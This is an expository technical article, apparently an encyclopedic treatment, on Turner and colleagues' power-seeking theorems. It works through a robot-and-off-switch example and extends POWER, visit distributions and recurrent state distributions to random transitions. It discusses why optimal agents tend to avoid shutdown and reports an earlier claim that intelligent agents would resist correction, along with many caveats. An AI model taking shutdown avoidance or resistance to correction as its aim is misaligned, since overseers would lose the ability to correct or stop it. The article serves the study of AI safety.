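# Power-Seeking Theorems in Environments with Random Transitions

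## Markov decision processes and what the power-seeking theorems claim

The power-seeking theorems concern what is optimal for agents with many different goals. They grew out of a conjecture in AI safety called the instrumental convergence thesis. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so very different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized a version of this conjecture in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make keeping options open optimal for most reward functions, and they argued that many environments with an off-switch have such symmetries.

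The power-seeking theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The outcome of an action may be random. Turner and colleagues' definitions allow for this, but every action in their running example has one certain outcome. They also warn that irregular randomness can make their symmetry conditions hard to satisfy. Working out how much of the theory still holds when outcomes are random therefore requires a few definitions.

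### A robot, two rooms and an off-switch

A rewardless MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Because it has no reward function, we can hold the environment fixed and ask which behavior would be optimal for different goals.

In a simplified variant of an environment that Turner and colleagues draw, a robot begins at a start state with two actions. One presses the off-switch and leads to a shutdown state, written $\varnothing$, where both actions do nothing. The other takes the robot into room A, which connects to room B. In either room the robot can stay put or cross to the other, but it can never return to the start. All of these transitions are deterministic. Entering room A becomes random if the doorway is narrow and the robot bumps into the off-switch on one attempt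 in ten. Then $T(\text{start}, \text{enter})$ puts probability 0.9 on A and 0.1 on $\varnothing$.

A terminal state is one that the agent can never leave. A 1-cycle is a state in which at least one action is certain to keep the agent there. Every terminal state is therefore a 1-cycle. Here $\varnothing$ is terminal, while A and B are 1-cycles but not terminal. If the floor of room A had even a small chance of tipping the robot out whichever action it took, A would no longer be a 1-cycle.

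A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The theorems use stationary deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state, so four states and two actions give $2^4 = 16$ policies. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects $R(s)$ for each time step it spends in $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy from a state $s$ is the expected total discounted reward when the agent starts in $s$ and follows that policy. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from $s$.

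Suppose the reward is 0 at the start, 0.6 in $\varnothing$, 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, and the doorway works. At $\gamma = 0.9$, immediate shutdown yields $0.9 \times 0.6 / 0.1 = 5.4$. Entering A, crossing to B and staying there yields $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.81 \times 0.9 / 0.1 = 7.47$, the highest value available. A less patient robot with $\gamma = 0.5$ should shut down immediately, which yields 0.60, because the low reward in A now counts for more and the trip to B yields only 0.55. The two options are equal at $\gamma = 4/7$. With the faulty doorway, the value of trying to enter at $\gamma = 0.9$ drops from 7.47 to about 7.26.

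As $\gamma$ approaches 1, these totals grow without limit, so the useful quantity becomes the long-run average reward per step. This average is 0.6 for shutdown, 0.9 for settling in B and 0.55 for shuttling between the rooms. The step through A no longer lowers the result, because a single step has no effect on an infinite average.

### POWER and optimality probability

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, with two corrections:

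$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The discount weights on the later steps sum to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the factor in front divides by this sum. POWER is therefore on the scale of one step's reward and has a finite limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

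Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 1$, only the state where the agent settles matters. If the agent can choose freely among $n$ terminal states, it picks the one with the highest reward, so its POWER is the expected maximum of $n$ draws. That maximum is below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so its expectation is $\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = n/(n+1)$.

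- With one terminal state, POWER is 1/2. This is the robot's position in $\varnothing$.
- With two, it is 2/3. The robot has this much in room A or B, where the end states are 1-cycles and the sum comes out the same.
- With three, it is 3/4. The robot has this much at the start, where it can still end up in $\varnothing$, A or B.

Each additional option adds less POWER than the one before, and a state the agent can only visit adds less than one where it can stay. For example, Turner and colleagues consider a state where the agent can either remain or alternate with a neighbour in which it cannot remain. At $\gamma = 1$, their formula gives this state a POWER of 7/12, which is between the values for one and two terminal states.

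An action seeks more POWER than another when the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. This expectation averages over the possible next states, which is how chance first enters the theory. Pressing the switch leads to a POWER of 1/2, and entering leads to 2/3. With the faulty doorway, the expected POWER from entering is $0.9 \times 2/3 + 0.1 \times 1/2 = 0.65$.

Optimality probability, a different measure, is the probability that some optimal policy takes the action in question when $R$ is drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. With uniform rewards, a working doorway and $\gamma = 1$, pressing the switch is optimal when $\varnothing$ is the best of the three end states, which has probability 1/3. Entering therefore has optimality probability 2/3.

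The definition of POWER does not imply that optimal policies seek it. POWER depends on how good the best future is on average, while optimality probability depends on how often a given action leads to the best future most efficiently. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first action has an optimality probability of only 1/3. The first state gives access to every end state that the second does, and to one more, but the route through it to the shared end states is longer. The first action is therefore optimal only if the extra end state is the best one.

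### What "for most reward functions" means

Both measures depend on $\mathcal{D}$. A distribution that puts all its weight on the reward function that is 1 in $\varnothing$ and 0 elsewhere gives $\varnothing$ a POWER of 1, the maximum, and gives rooms A and B a POWER of 0. So a claim about what agents "tend" to do seems to need a prior over goals, which nobody has. Turner and colleagues avoid needing one by comparing each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same numbers to different states. The set of all these permutations is the reward function's orbit.

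The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the robot's three end states in six ways, and each assignment makes one of the two starting actions optimal at $\gamma = 1$.

| Reward of $\varnothing$ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Optimal action at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | press the switch |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | press the switch |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | enter |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | enter |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | enter |
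| 0 | 5 | 10 | enter |

Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote, which entering wins four to two. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes the same four-to-two count for the video game Pac-Man, where the three outcomes are death by ghost, a cherry and an apple.

The result does not depend on the choice of 10, 5 and 0. Whenever a reward function makes pressing the switch strictly better, swapping the rewards of $\varnothing$ and A makes entering strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many permutations of the rewards make entering strictly better as make pressing the switch strictly better. The formal definition also permutes the reward of the start state, which gives 24 permutations for four distinct numbers. Entering is better under 16 of them, and pressing the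 switch is better under the other 8.

"For most reward functions" then means that in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy the inequality as strictly violate it. This is weaker than the phrase suggests, because an equal split qualifies. Turner and colleagues need an extra condition (that one side has strictly more options) to show that the reverse statement fails. Ties don't count for either side. For example, if $\varnothing$ and A are worth 1 and B is worth 0, both actions are optimal, so that permutation is a tie. A reward function that is the same everywhere is the only member of its orbit and is also a tie, so the condition holds with zero members on each side.

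The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions, where a permutation changes which state gets which reward distribution. When the rewards are independent and identically distributed, as in the uniform example, permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged. Its orbit therefore has one member, and a statement about "most" of the orbit becomes an ordinary inequality for that distribution.

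The count weights every permutation equally. Turner and colleagues note that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to arise in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the permutations that fall inside a chosen set of reward vectors. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself, arguing that we can learn little about an agent with a given goal from what most permutations of that goal would favour.

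### What the theorems claim

Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures available after another. Then, under some further conditions on which states each action can reach, the first action leads to at least as much POWER and is optimal at least as often, for most reward functions. In a related result, agents that maximise average reward tend not to settle in any given 1-cycle when others are available. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because a terminal shutdown state is a 1-cycle that the agent can't leave.

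These are sufficient conditions, so the theorems don't settle whether power-seeking is optimal for most goals when the symmetry is missing. They cover optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that they assume goals take the form of a discounted sum of rewards over time. POWER is also a modest notion of power. Thorstad points out that an agent which puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals may be trying to benefit humanity or save the whales.

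These theorems are not about trained AI systems. Turner and colleagues write that learned policies are rarely optimal and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. In a footnote to one version of the paper, they also say that they assume the reward function reasonably describes a trained agent's goals, which is sometimes untrue. Turner's view of the practical lesson has changed considerably. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he took the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. In May 2023, he added a note to his earlier blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. *The Veto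 Variable* (2026), which is otherwise sympathetic to the theorems, describes it as still an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### Which kind of chance is at issue

Random transitions are part of the environment. The robot with the faulty doorway is uncertain only about where it will land when it tries to enter. It can see that it is at the start, knows that one attempt in ten fails, chooses to enter without randomizing, and sees where it lands.

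Random policies are different from random transitions. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the switch and the door has a random policy, even if the door works perfectly. The main theorems admit only deterministic policies. This restriction doesn't reduce the reward an agent can achieve, because in a known and fully observed MDP every reward function has an optimal policy that never randomises. Tarsney's decision trees separate the two kinds of randomness. Chance nodes have fixed probabilities, and a strategy may or may not randomise at the nodes where the agent chooses. Thorstad's summary conflates them. It gives every action one certain result and says that the original theorems also cover "stochastic policies", but the generalisation it leaves out is to random transitions.

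Hidden states are a separate issue because they limit which policies the agent can follow. A policy can use only what the agent observes, so if the doorway works but the robot has no sensor to tell room A from room B, it cannot follow the policy "cross if in A, stay if in B". Turner and colleagues leave partially observable environments to future work.

Finally, the agent may not know the transition probabilities. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a deterministic environment in which the agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. In the left-hand state, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. In the right-hand state, one action leads to a third terminal state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right-hand state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, since the agent can reach three terminal states from it, compared with two from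 the left-hand state. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost never find the two actions that lead to the third and fourth terminal states, so the left-hand state is more useful to it. POWER doesn't account for this difficulty because it is defined by what the best policy achieves, whether or not the agent could discover that policy.

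## From counting paths to visit distributions

The early versions of the power-seeking theorems covered only environments in which every action has one certain result. An option in such an environment is a path through the states, and the arguments about long-run behavior compare the places where paths can end. This approach fails when transitions are random, because an agent that follows a fixed policy may take a different path each time. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced each path with a vector of how often the agent is expected to be in each state.

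### One policy, one path

If every transition is deterministic, the policy and the starting state determine the whole path. Because there are finitely many states, the agent must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and from there it repeats the same loop forever. Every policy therefore traces a path that passes through some states once and then enters a cycle, which is an opening lemma in the April 2020 version of the paper. When the robot with two rooms and an off-switch presses the switch, its path ends in a cycle of length one at $\varnothing$. If it enters and then shuttles between the rooms, the cycle has length two.

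At $\gamma = 1$, a policy's value is the average reward around its cycle, so the states before the cycle don't matter. If the agent can get from state $s$ to state $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$. For any reward function, an agent at $s$ can walk to $s'$ and continue to the best cycle available from there, and the finite walk doesn't change the long-run average. The optimal value at $s$ is therefore at least the optimal value at $s'$ for every reward function, and so also on average. Two states that can reach each other, such as rooms A and B, must have equal POWER. No action ever increases an agent's POWER at $\gamma = 1$, since the agent could already reach the new state from the old one.

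Optimality probability can be calculated by counting. Suppose rewards are independent and identically distributed, with a continuous distribution so that ties have probability zero. If the agent can reach $n$ different 1-cycles, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. If longer cycles cannot beat the best of them, a set of $k$ of these 1-cycles contains the optimal one with probability $k/n$. This applies to the robot because shuttling between A and B never beats staying in the better room, so entering is optimal with probability 2/3, as found earlier.

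Turner and colleagues apply this to an environment from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent starts at $s_1$ and gets a reward for reaching $s_3$, and its optimal policy avoids $s_2$. A different reward function could make $s_2$ the best place to go, but the counting argument shows that most don't. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of the eleven states where the agent can stay is equally likely to be the best one. So 10/11 of reward functions make it optimal to avoid settling in $s_2$, whatever distribution the rewards come from. This holds for Blackwell-optimal policies, which are optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1.

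Let $s_2$ stand for shutdown, and suppose the agent ends up there unless it acts to prevent it. Preventing shutdown is then optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however many steps it takes, because a finite number of steps doesn't affect the long-run average. With 99 other end states instead of ten, the share would be 99/100.

The fraction is exact, but it depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If we merged the ten other end states into one, with a single reward from the same distribution, the fraction would drop to 1/2. The direction of the result is therefore more trustworthy than the number. The argument also assumes that prevention works every time.

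### What chance breaks

When transitions are random, a policy no longer determines a single cycle. With the faulty doorway, the robot's policy "enter, cross to B, stay there" has two possible paths, one ending in B and the other in $\varnothing$. In other environments, a single policy can have infinitely many paths. For example, if an action leads back to the same state half the time, the agent may need any number of attempts to leave.

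"Reach" can also mean either that some policy gets the agent from $s$ to $s'$ with positive probability or that some policy does so with probability 1. The two meanings are equivalent when transitions are deterministic. The proof that $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ requires probability 1 because it relies on the agent actually arriving at $s'$.

At $\gamma = 1$, a delay in reaching the same options does not change a state's POWER. Consider a hub from which the agent can choose freely among three terminal states. With independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the hub's POWER is 0.75. Suppose another state has only one action, which leads to the hub with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to the same state. The agent needs two attempts on average but eventually reaches the hub with probability 1, so this state also has a POWER of 0.75.

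If we change where the failed attempts go, the result breaks. Let the only action lead to the hub with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a separate terminal state, which has a POWER of 0.5. The agent can still reach the hub, in the sense that it has a positive probability of getting there. But its POWER is now

$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.625,$$

which is less than the hub's 0.75.

There is a weaker result that survives. Suppose rewards are independent and identically distributed with mean $\mu$, and some policy takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $p$. Then

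$$\text{POWER}(s,1) \geq p\,\text{POWER}(s',1) + (1-p)\,\mu.$$

The agent can follow this policy and, if it arrives at $s'$, switch to whatever is best for its reward function. If it never arrives, it visits states chosen without regard to their rewards, which are worth $\mu$ on average. The two sides of the bound are equal in the example, so a tighter bound would require knowing more about the environment.

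The claim that no action increases POWER at $\gamma = 1$ must likewise be restated in terms of expectations. Whichever action the agent takes, the expected POWER of the next state is no higher than the POWER of the current one. A random transition can still raise the agent's POWER. In the example, the agent's POWER goes from 0.625 to either 0.75 or 0.5, which average 0.625. Turner and colleagues prove that at $\gamma = 1$, any action that is certain to keep the agent in its current state is maximally POWER-seeking.

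Later versions of the paper specify the type of reachability. In one result, two states can each reach the other in one step with probability 1. If rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, their POWER differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$. For rooms A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the difference is at most 0.1, and it approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Counting end states also fails when transitions are random. Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to terminal state $x$ for certain, and the other tosses a fair coin between terminal states $y$ and $z$. The coin toss can reach two of the three end states, so by the counting rule it would be optimal with probability 2/3. But the agent can't choose between $y$ and $z$, so the coin toss is worth only their average. With uniformly distributed rewards, it is optimal half the time. Other rewards can favor either action.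 If the three rewards are 10, 1 and 0, the coin toss is optimal under four of the six assignments, since $x$ is better only when it gets the 10. If they are 10, 9 and 0, $x$ is optimal under four of the six. So neither action is optimal for most reward functions in the sense of the theorems.

POWER is also lower. With uniform rewards, this agent's POWER at $\gamma = 1$ is 31/48, or about 0.646. That is less than the 2/3 it would have with a free choice between just two terminal states, even though it might end up in any of three.

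### The visit distribution

The problem in these examples is that a list of reachable states leaves out how likely the agent is to get to them. The visit distribution keeps this information. Write $\mathbf{e}_s$ for the vector with a 1 in the entry for state $s$ and 0 everywhere else. If the agent starts at $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, the state $s_t$ it occupies at time $t$ is random, and the expected value of $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is the list of probabilities of being in each state at that time. The visit distribution adds up these lists, with the usual discount:

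$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right].$$

Each entry is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to one state. Equivalently, if the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, the entry is the expected undiscounted number of visits before it ends.

For calculation it helps to put the policy's transition probabilities in a matrix $\mathbf{T}^\pi$, where the column for each state lists the probabilities of the next state. Multiplying by this matrix moves the distribution forward one step, so $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}] = (\mathbf{T}^\pi)^t \mathbf{e}_s$. The total number of visits consists of the present one plus everything that follows, which gives the equation $\mathbf{f} = \mathbf{e}_s + \gamma \mathbf{T}^\pi \mathbf{f}$. Its solution is

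$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \left(\mathbf{I} - \gamma \mathbf{T}^\pi\right)^{-1}\mathbf{e}_s.$$

For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose an action leads from the start to terminal state $x$ with probability 0.8 and to terminal state $y$ with probability 0.2. With the states in the order start, $x$, $y$, the matrix is

$$\mathbf{T}^\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

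The agent visits the start once and never returns, so the first entry is 1. The equation for $x$ is $f_x = 0.9\,(0.8 \times 1 + f_x)$, which gives $f_x = 7.2$. The equation for $y$ is $f_y = 0.9\,(0.2 \times 1 + f_y)$, which gives $f_y = 1.8$. The visit distribution is therefore $(1,\ 7.2,\ 1.8)$.

These entries sum to 10, as do the entries of every visit distribution at this discount rate. At each time step, the probabilities of being in each state sum to 1, so the discounted total is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states.

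The value of a policy follows directly. The expected reward at time $t$ is the probability of each state multiplied by that state's reward, added up over the states. Summing over time with the discount gives

$$V^\pi_R(s,\gamma) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^\top \mathbf{r},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the reward function written as a vector. If the start is worth 0, $x$ is worth 0.5 and $y$ is worth 1, the policy in the example has a value of $7.2 \times 0.5 + 1.8 \times 1 = 5.4$. The transition probabilities affect the visit distribution and nothing else in this formula. Any proof that uses only the vectors and their dot products with rewards therefore works for random transitions exactly as it does for certain ones.

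The robot example shows how a random transition affects the vectors. The robot has 16 policies but only four different visit distributions from the start state, because many policies differ only in the actions they choose at states the robot never reaches. The table gives the four distributions at $\gamma = 0.9$, with the states in the order start, $\varnothing$, A, B.

| Policy from the start | Doorway works | Doorway fails one time in ten |
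|---|---|---|
| press the switch | (1, 9, 0, 0) | (1, 9, 0, 0) |
| enter, stay in A | (1, 0, 9, 0) | (1, 0.9, 8.1, 0) |
| enter, cross, stay in B | (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1) | (1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29) |
| enter, shuttle between rooms | (1, 0, 4.74, 4.26) | (1, 0.9, 4.26, 3.84) |

In each of the last three rows, the vector for the faulty doorway is nine-tenths of the vector for the working one plus one-tenth of the vector for pressing the switch. So for any reward function, the fault shrinks the difference in value between entering and pressing the switch by a tenth but never changes its sign. The robot should therefore do what it would have done with a working doorway, and its optimality probabilities are unchanged. With uniform rewards, the POWER of the start at $\gamma = 1$ drops from 0.75 to 0.725. This is a special case because failure has the same result as an action the robot could have chosen anyway.

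Replacing a policy with a vector loses some information. Compare an agent that tosses a coin once and then stays forever in either $x$ or $y$ with an agent that alternates between $x$ and $y$. In the long run both expect to spend half their time in each state, so at $\gamma = 1$ they have equal value under every reward function. A person might still prefer one to the other, because only the coin toss risks leaving the agent in the worse state forever. No reward function on these states can express that preference. Tarsney points out that the theorems assume goals take the form of discounted sums. This matters more when chance is involved, because the assumption then also rules out caring about risk.

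### Which visit distributions matter

Some visit distributions, such as the one for the robot's shuttling, don't affect the optimal value. With a working doorway and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shuttling vector is a weighted average of the vectors for staying in A and staying in B, with weights of about 0.47 and 0.53. Its value is the same weighted average of their values and can't be higher than both, so shuttling may tie for best but is never the only best option.

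Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if, for some reward function and some discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, its value is strictly higher than that of every other visit distribution from the same state. In symbols, $\mathbf{f}$ is non-dominated when some $\mathbf{r}$ and $\gamma$ satisfy

$$\mathbf{f}(\gamma)^\top \mathbf{r} > \max_{\mathbf{f}' \neq \mathbf{f}} \mathbf{f}'(\gamma)^\top \mathbf{r}.$$

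The inequality must be strict because a definition that allowed ties would exclude no visit distributions. The entries of every visit distribution sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if a reward function gives every state the same reward $c$, every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$. Every visit distribution is therefore optimal for that reward function.

The definition has a simple geometric meaning. The convex hull of a set of vectors consists of all their weighted averages. With two vectors it is a line segment, and with three it is usually a triangle. For any weights $w_i$ that are non-negative and sum to 1,

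$$\left(\sum_i w_i \mathbf{f}_i\right)^{\!\top} \mathbf{r} = \sum_i w_i \left(\mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{r}\right) \leq \max_i\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{r}.$$

So no weighted average has a higher value than the best of the vectors being averaged. Since the hull also contains the original vectors, the best value over the hull equals the best value over the set. At a given discount rate, a visit distribution is the unique best one for some reward function exactly when it is a corner of the hull. The hull of the robot's four vectors is a triangle with shuttling on one edge, and the three corners are the non-dominated options.

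Random policies add only points inside the hull or on its boundary, because a visit distribution outside the hull would be strictly better than every deterministic policy for some reward function, and no random policy is.

Whether we can ignore a random transition depends on the agent's other actions. The action that leads to $x$ with probability 0.8 and to $y$ with probability 0.2 has the vector $0.8\,(1,9,0) + 0.2\,(1,0,9)$. If other actions lead to $x$ and to $y$ for certain, this action is dominated and we can ignore it. If the agent has no such actions, then $(1,9,0)$ and $(1,0,9)$ are not among its visit distributions, and the mixture may well be a corner of the hull.

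The same picture explains optimality probability. The reward functions for which a particular visit distribution is optimal form a convex cone, because multiplying one of them by a positive number or averaging any two gives another reward function in the set. The probability that the visit distribution is optimal is the probability of drawing a reward function from its cone. The cones of the non-dominated visit distributions cover the whole space and overlap only at their boundaries, where there are ties. Under a continuous distribution over reward functions, ties have probability zero, so the cones' probabilities sum to 1. When every option was a path to a 1-cycle, these probabilities were equal and we could find them by counting. With random transitions, the cones still exist, but they may have different sizes.

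The definition asks for only one discount rate, which might suggest that an option could matter at $\gamma = 0.5$ and be irrelevant at $\gamma = 0.9$. Turner and colleagues prove that this cannot happen between 0 and 1. Take a reward function with an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and optimal value function $V$ at one discount rate. For a new discount rate $\gamma'$, define a new reward function by

$$R'(s) = V(s) - \gamma'\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(\text{next state under } \pi^*)\right].$$

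With these rewards and the new discount rate, $\pi^*$ again has value $V$. Another action would improve on $\pi^*$ only if it gave the next state a higher expected $V$, which is the same condition as at the old rate. So the same policies are optimal, and a visit distribution that was uniquely optimal at the old rate is uniquely optimal at the new rate for the new reward function. The argument uses only expected values of the next state, so it also holds when transitions are random.

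At $\gamma = 1$, chance does make a difference. Suppose an agent can go to one of three waiting rooms, each of which it passes through once. The first leads to terminal state $x$, the second to terminal state $y$, and the third to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. If the third room has a high enough reward, going there is uniquely best at any discount rate between 0 and 1. But at $\gamma = 1$ the rewards in the waiting rooms don't count, and the third option is worth only the average of $x$ and $y$, so it is never uniquely best. Turner and colleagues conjectured that this can't happen to a non-dominated option in a deterministic environment. They also gave a counterexample with random transitions, where a single policy can settle in different parts of the environment on different runs.

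### The POWER that an action seeks

An action with a random result doesn't lead to a single state whose POWER we can look up, which is why the comparison between actions uses the expected POWER of the next state. In symbols, action $a$ seeks more POWER than action $a'$ at state $s$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_a \sim T(s,a)}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{s_{a'} \sim T(s,a')}\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right].$$

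This calculation finds the best the agent can do from each possible next state, then averages the results. That order is right because the agent sees which state it has reached before it acts again. A policy specifies an action for every state, so a single policy can include the best response to each outcome.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two hubs, and each hub offers a free choice among its own three terminal states. With uniform rewards at $\gamma = 1$, each hub has a POWER of 0.75, so the action's expected POWER is also 0.75. Pooling all six terminal states would give 6/7, or about 0.86, which is too high because the agent can choose only among the three states at the hub it reaches. If the agent had to commit to "left", "middle" or "right" without seeing which hub it was in, each choice would be worth the average of two rewards, and the best of the three would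 have an expected value of only 0.675. That is too low because the agent sees its hub before choosing.

An action's expected POWER can differ from the POWER of the state where the agent takes it. At the start, the robot with the working doorway has a POWER of 0.75. Entering leads to a POWER of 0.67 and pressing the switch leads to 0.5, so both actions reduce it. The start has more POWER than either result because the robot can still choose the action that suits its reward function. Entering seeks more POWER only in comparison with pressing the switch, and Turner and colleagues intend power-seeking to be relative in this way.

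The definition ranks the actions at one state but doesn't completely rank policies, because a policy can take the action that seeks the most POWER at one state and the action that seeks the least at the next. Turner and colleagues compare such a policy to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. The ranking of actions can also change with the discount rate, since a state with many immediate neighbours may offer few long-run options.

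### When the theorems began to allow for chance

Turner first published this line of work as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. In the April 2020 version, Turner and colleagues noted that they had treated only deterministic environments. In late July 2020, Turner listed the assumptions of his initial work in a blog post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, where he marked determinism as relaxed and wrote that the paper already handled random transitions. The extension was therefore made between April and late July 2020.

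Some results for deterministic environments were not extended to random transitions. Turner and colleagues worked out exactly when a deterministic environment allows the optimal action to change with the discount rate, but they could only conjecture that some form of this result holds when transitions are random. They also show that at $\gamma = 0$ the actions that seek the most POWER lead to the states with the most possible next states. This result requires every nearby action to have a deterministic outcome, for the same reason that counting end states fails when a coin toss determines which one is reached.

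Allowing random transitions was a separate step from allowing other reward distributions. The July 2020 post still assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed. It originally included proof sketches for other distributions, but Turner removed them because he had come to think that the actual theorems would look different. A later version of the paper, which already covered random transitions, still made the assumption. Turner and colleagues explained there that they could prove little of interest without it, because a reward distribution can be tailored to make any action likely to be optimal. They later overcame this difficulty by comparing each distribution with its permutations.

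## Long-run results: where the agent ends up and whether it avoids shutdown

The theorems about shutdown concern the case $\gamma = 1$, where only an agent's long-run average reward matters. With random transitions, a policy no longer determines a single cycle, so Turner and colleagues replace the cycle with a recurrent state distribution (RSD), the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state.

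### Recurrent state distributions

To find a policy's RSD, multiply its visit distribution by $1-\gamma$, so that the entries sum to 1, and let $\gamma$ approach 1:

$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\, \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

States that the agent only passes through get zero weight in the limit. For example, if the robot with the faulty doorway follows the policy "enter, cross, stay in B", its visit distribution at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $(1,\ 0.9,\ 0.81,\ 7.29)$, with the states in the order start, $\varnothing$, A, B. Its RSD is $(0,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0.9)$, because one attempt in ten ends in shutdown and the rest end in B.

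The discounted share of time the robot spends in each state converges even when the long-run probability of being in that state, a simpler measure, doesn't exist. For example, if the robot shuttles between A and B, the probability that it is in A alternates between two values forever.

A policy's average reward is $\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{r}$, so POWER at $\gamma = 1$ is the expected value of the best available RSD:

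$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,1) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{r} \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{d} \in \text{RSD}(s)} \mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{r}\right].$$

As with visit distributions, an RSD is non-dominated if it is the unique best one for some reward function, and only non-dominated RSDs affect the maximum.

### States with more long-run options have more POWER

One set of vectors contains a copy of another if it includes every vector in the other set after some states are swapped in pairs. In Proposition 6.12, Turner and colleagues show that if the RSDs available from a state $s$ contain a copy of the non-dominated RSDs available from a state $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ at $\gamma = 1$ for most reward distributions. If $s$ also has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, it is false that $s'$ has at least as much POWER as $s$ at $\gamma = 1$ for most reward distributions.

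For example, the only RSD available from $\varnothing$ is $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$, in which the agent spends all its time in $\varnothing$. Swapping $\varnothing$ and A turns $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$ into $\mathbf{e}_A$, which is available from room A. Since $\mathbf{e}_B$ is also available from room A, room A has more POWER than $\varnothing$ for most reward distributions.

How the agent reaches an RSD doesn't matter, but the RSD's exact probabilities do. With a working doorway, the agent can achieve $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$, $\mathbf{e}_A$ and $\mathbf{e}_B$ from the start, so the start has at least as much POWER as room A. With the faulty doorway, the agent can no longer achieve $\mathbf{e}_A$ or $\mathbf{e}_B$ from the start, only mixtures of each with $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$, so the proposition doesn't apply.

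The ranking itself also fails. Assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to $\varnothing$, A and B. In the two assignments where $\varnothing$ gets the 10, the start is worth 10 and room A is worth 5. In the other four, room A is worth 10 and the start is worth 9 or 9.5, so room A is worth more in four of the six assignments. Under uniform rewards, the start still has more POWER (0.725 against 0.667), because its advantage is less frequent but larger. A distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards is the only member of its orbit, so neither state has at least as much POWER as the other for most reward distributions.

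### Where average-optimal policies settle

A policy is average-optimal if it achieves the highest possible average reward from every state. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs, $D$ and $D'$, that are both available from the same state. It has two conditions:

- $D$ contains a copy of $D'$.
- No state that gets a positive share of time in $D$ or $D'$ also gets one in any of the remaining non-dominated RSDs.

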